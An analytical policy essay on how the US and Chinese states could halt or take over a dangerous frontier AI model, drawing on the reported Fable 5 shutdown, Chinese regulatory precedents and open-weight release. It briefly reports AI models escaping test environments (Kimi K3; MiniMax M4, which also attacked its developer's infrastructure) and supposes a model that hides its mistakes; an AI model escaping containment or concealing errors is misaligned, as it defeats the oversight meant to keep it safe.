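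The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* states that the government reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

A government can therefore stop an advanced model within hours without owning any of the company. China's internet regulator acted about as quickly against Didi, two days after its listing. But Fable 5 was easy to do without, because it had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Ministries and banks that had spent years building their systems around a model could not replace it that quickly in either country.

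The legal basis was weak. The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence from that moment on. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. These controls cover the release of technology to foreigners, but someone who queries Fable never receives its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that regulators had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, although the order applied to foreigners from every country.

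China's rules on generative AI allow officials to suspend a registered chatbot. But if officials wanted to run the company, they would have to improvise, much as the Commerce Department did when it used export law to withdraw a product.

Anthropic publicly objected on the day of the order. It said the government had shown it only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein's summary, former White House adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious danger and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's view. On 23 June another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government over the order.

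It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer contradicting its regulator like this, or a customer suing. Still, the objections probably mattered less than Anthropic's private talks with the government, in which the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious use. The Atlantic Council notes that the government published no criteria for such an order and offered no appeal.

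The motive was also in dispute, as it was with Didi. The Pentagon had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes the resulting concern that the government could use safety tools to discipline disobedient companies.

Washington has since made its role more regular but not much clearer. In August it reportedly completed a framework for reviewing advanced models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this framework voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

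### Would state control make a shutdown likelier?

The Anthropic case weakens the common argument that state control would help because private shareholders could no longer block a shutdown. The company obeyed within hours despite having private owners. Shareholders can cause more trouble over a sale or compensation than over a shutdown order.

A better argument is that the Chinese state would lose more from a dangerous model than its developer would. Suppose that each month the model earns its developer 2 billion yuan and causes expected damage of 10 billion, mostly to customers. If the developer must pay for a tenth of that damage, it still gains 1 billion by carrying on. The state owns many of the banks and factories that would suffer, so it would bear much more of the 10 billion and has a stronger reason to stop the model. It can also order its own companies to use a replacement and cover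 their costs while they switch.

This assumes that the officials making the decision care about the total damage. They might care more about an outage that people would blame on them immediately than about hidden damage that could surface years later, after someone else has taken over. Officials hid problems at Baoshang and, more recently, in banks' loans to Vanke. Those who had approved a model for their own ministry would be tempted to hide its problems too.

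State ownership would add to the conflict of interest. Angela Huyue Zhang, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, argues that the government already makes AI policy, invests in developers, supplies and buys from them, and regulates them. If it took over a developer, it would be judging the safety of its own product. Huarong is a discouraging precedent because the Ministry of Finance owned most of it and still failed to stop its chairman's misconduct.

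The state's financial interest in AI is also growing, though outsiders can't easily measure it. WireScreen found that 18 government bodies hold 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company, some of it through several layers of ownership. In June 2026 the central government's AI fund was completing talks to invest in DeepSeek, according to The Wire China. The later report of DeepSeek's $15 billion funding round named two private investors, so the fund may have stayed out or taken part less visibly.

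Rivalry with the United States could delay a shutdown further. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Beijing has repeatedly promoted technology for growth when it felt technologically vulnerable and tightened control when it felt strong. CNAS adds that the Party considers advanced AI essential to its military modernisation and political control. If the faulty model was China's best and American developers were ahead, many officials would want to keep it running during repairs.

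State control would thus make a shutdown easier to carry out, but it could make officials less willing to order one. If the danger was obvious and other models could do the work, the state would probably act faster than a private owner. State ownership would more likely cause delay if the fault was disputed and the government used the model, which was among the leading ones. The imagined case is closer to the second situation, at least until the model does visible damage.

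### Why a bank is a poor guide to a harmful model

The two-year delay at Baoshang was expensive, but officials could still protect depositors afterwards because they could replace the lost money. An AI system might disable a power grid or help someone make a weapon within hours, and no fund could reverse any resulting deaths.

Didi-style restrictions would also work less well. Suppose customers give the model 50 million tasks a day and it does something dangerous in one of every million, or 50 times a day. A ban on new customers would not reduce that number. Cutting use by 90 percent would reduce it to 5 a day, which is still about 900 over six months. Requiring people to approve the model's actions should help more, but only if they can recognise the dangerous ones, and the model in this scenario hides its mistakes.

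Public guarantees would be little help either. When the PBOC backed Bank of Jinzhou's debt, lenders returned because they no longer had to worry about the bank's condition. A government promise to compensate an AI developer's customers might likewise persuade them to keep using the model, which would prolong the danger.

### Models that anyone can copy

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Khawam (2026) emphasises in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. A takeover would give officials the company's servers, staff and unreleased work, but not control over the copies others already have.

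Beijing could not fully recall Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model that got out of a British test environment in August, because the company has published its weights. If testers found a dangerous fault in it now, Beijing could order Moonshot to stop offering it and Chinese cloud companies to delete their copies. Foreign users could keep theirs, and a corrected version would reach only those who chose to install it.

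Publishing a model's weights also makes its developer less central. If Moonshot closed, a bank that ran Kimi on its own computers could keep using it. Officials would therefore have less reason to rescue the company to prevent disruption, and seizing it would do less for safety. A takeover would be most useful for a closed model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers.

Beijing has been aware of the problem for some time. A roadmap from China's main AI standards body shows growing concern about the abuse of open models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Developers have become more cautious too. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax reserved some capabilities of its M4 model for a few Chinese research institutions and restricted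 them in the public release. In tests, M4 had escaped a restricted environment and attacked the company's own infrastructure. DeepSeek has adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The longer a developer holds back the weights, the more time officials have to act while they can still stop the model.

### The rival forecast: an abrupt ban

Beijing might skip the stages and shut the developer down. It did something similar to the tutoring companies, and it could do so again if an accident shocked the leadership after years of lax enforcement.

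The end of personalised AI agents on two of China's largest chatbots offers some support for this forecast, because it fits a ban on one dangerous function better than a ban on a company. Doubao and Qwen both announced they would close these features on 15 July 2026, the day new rules on human-like AI services took effect (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). Some users complained about losing long-standing companions, but the chatbots survived, and Doubao gave users until 15 October to save their conversations. However, Doubao called the change a product adjustment, and an industry observer thought weak commercial prospects had also played a part.

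An abrupt ban would be more likely if the danger came from what customers were paying for. Tutoring companies could not remove the lessons that officials disliked, and an AI developer might be unable to remove dangerous behaviour without making the model useless. Visible deaths or a political threat to the Party would also make a ban more likely. If the pattern that the Carnegie Endowment describes continues, a ban would also be more likely if the incident happened when the leadership felt secure in its technological position.

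Practical preparations would be the best early evidence of how Beijing would act. If it required ministries and banks to keep a second supplier and practise working without the first, it could ban a developer overnight with tolerable disruption. A law allowing regulators to appoint managers at AI companies would point towards a staged takeover instead. For now, a ban on the whole company looks less likely than restrictions followed by a slow change of control, mainly because so many state bodies would need a replacement at the same time.
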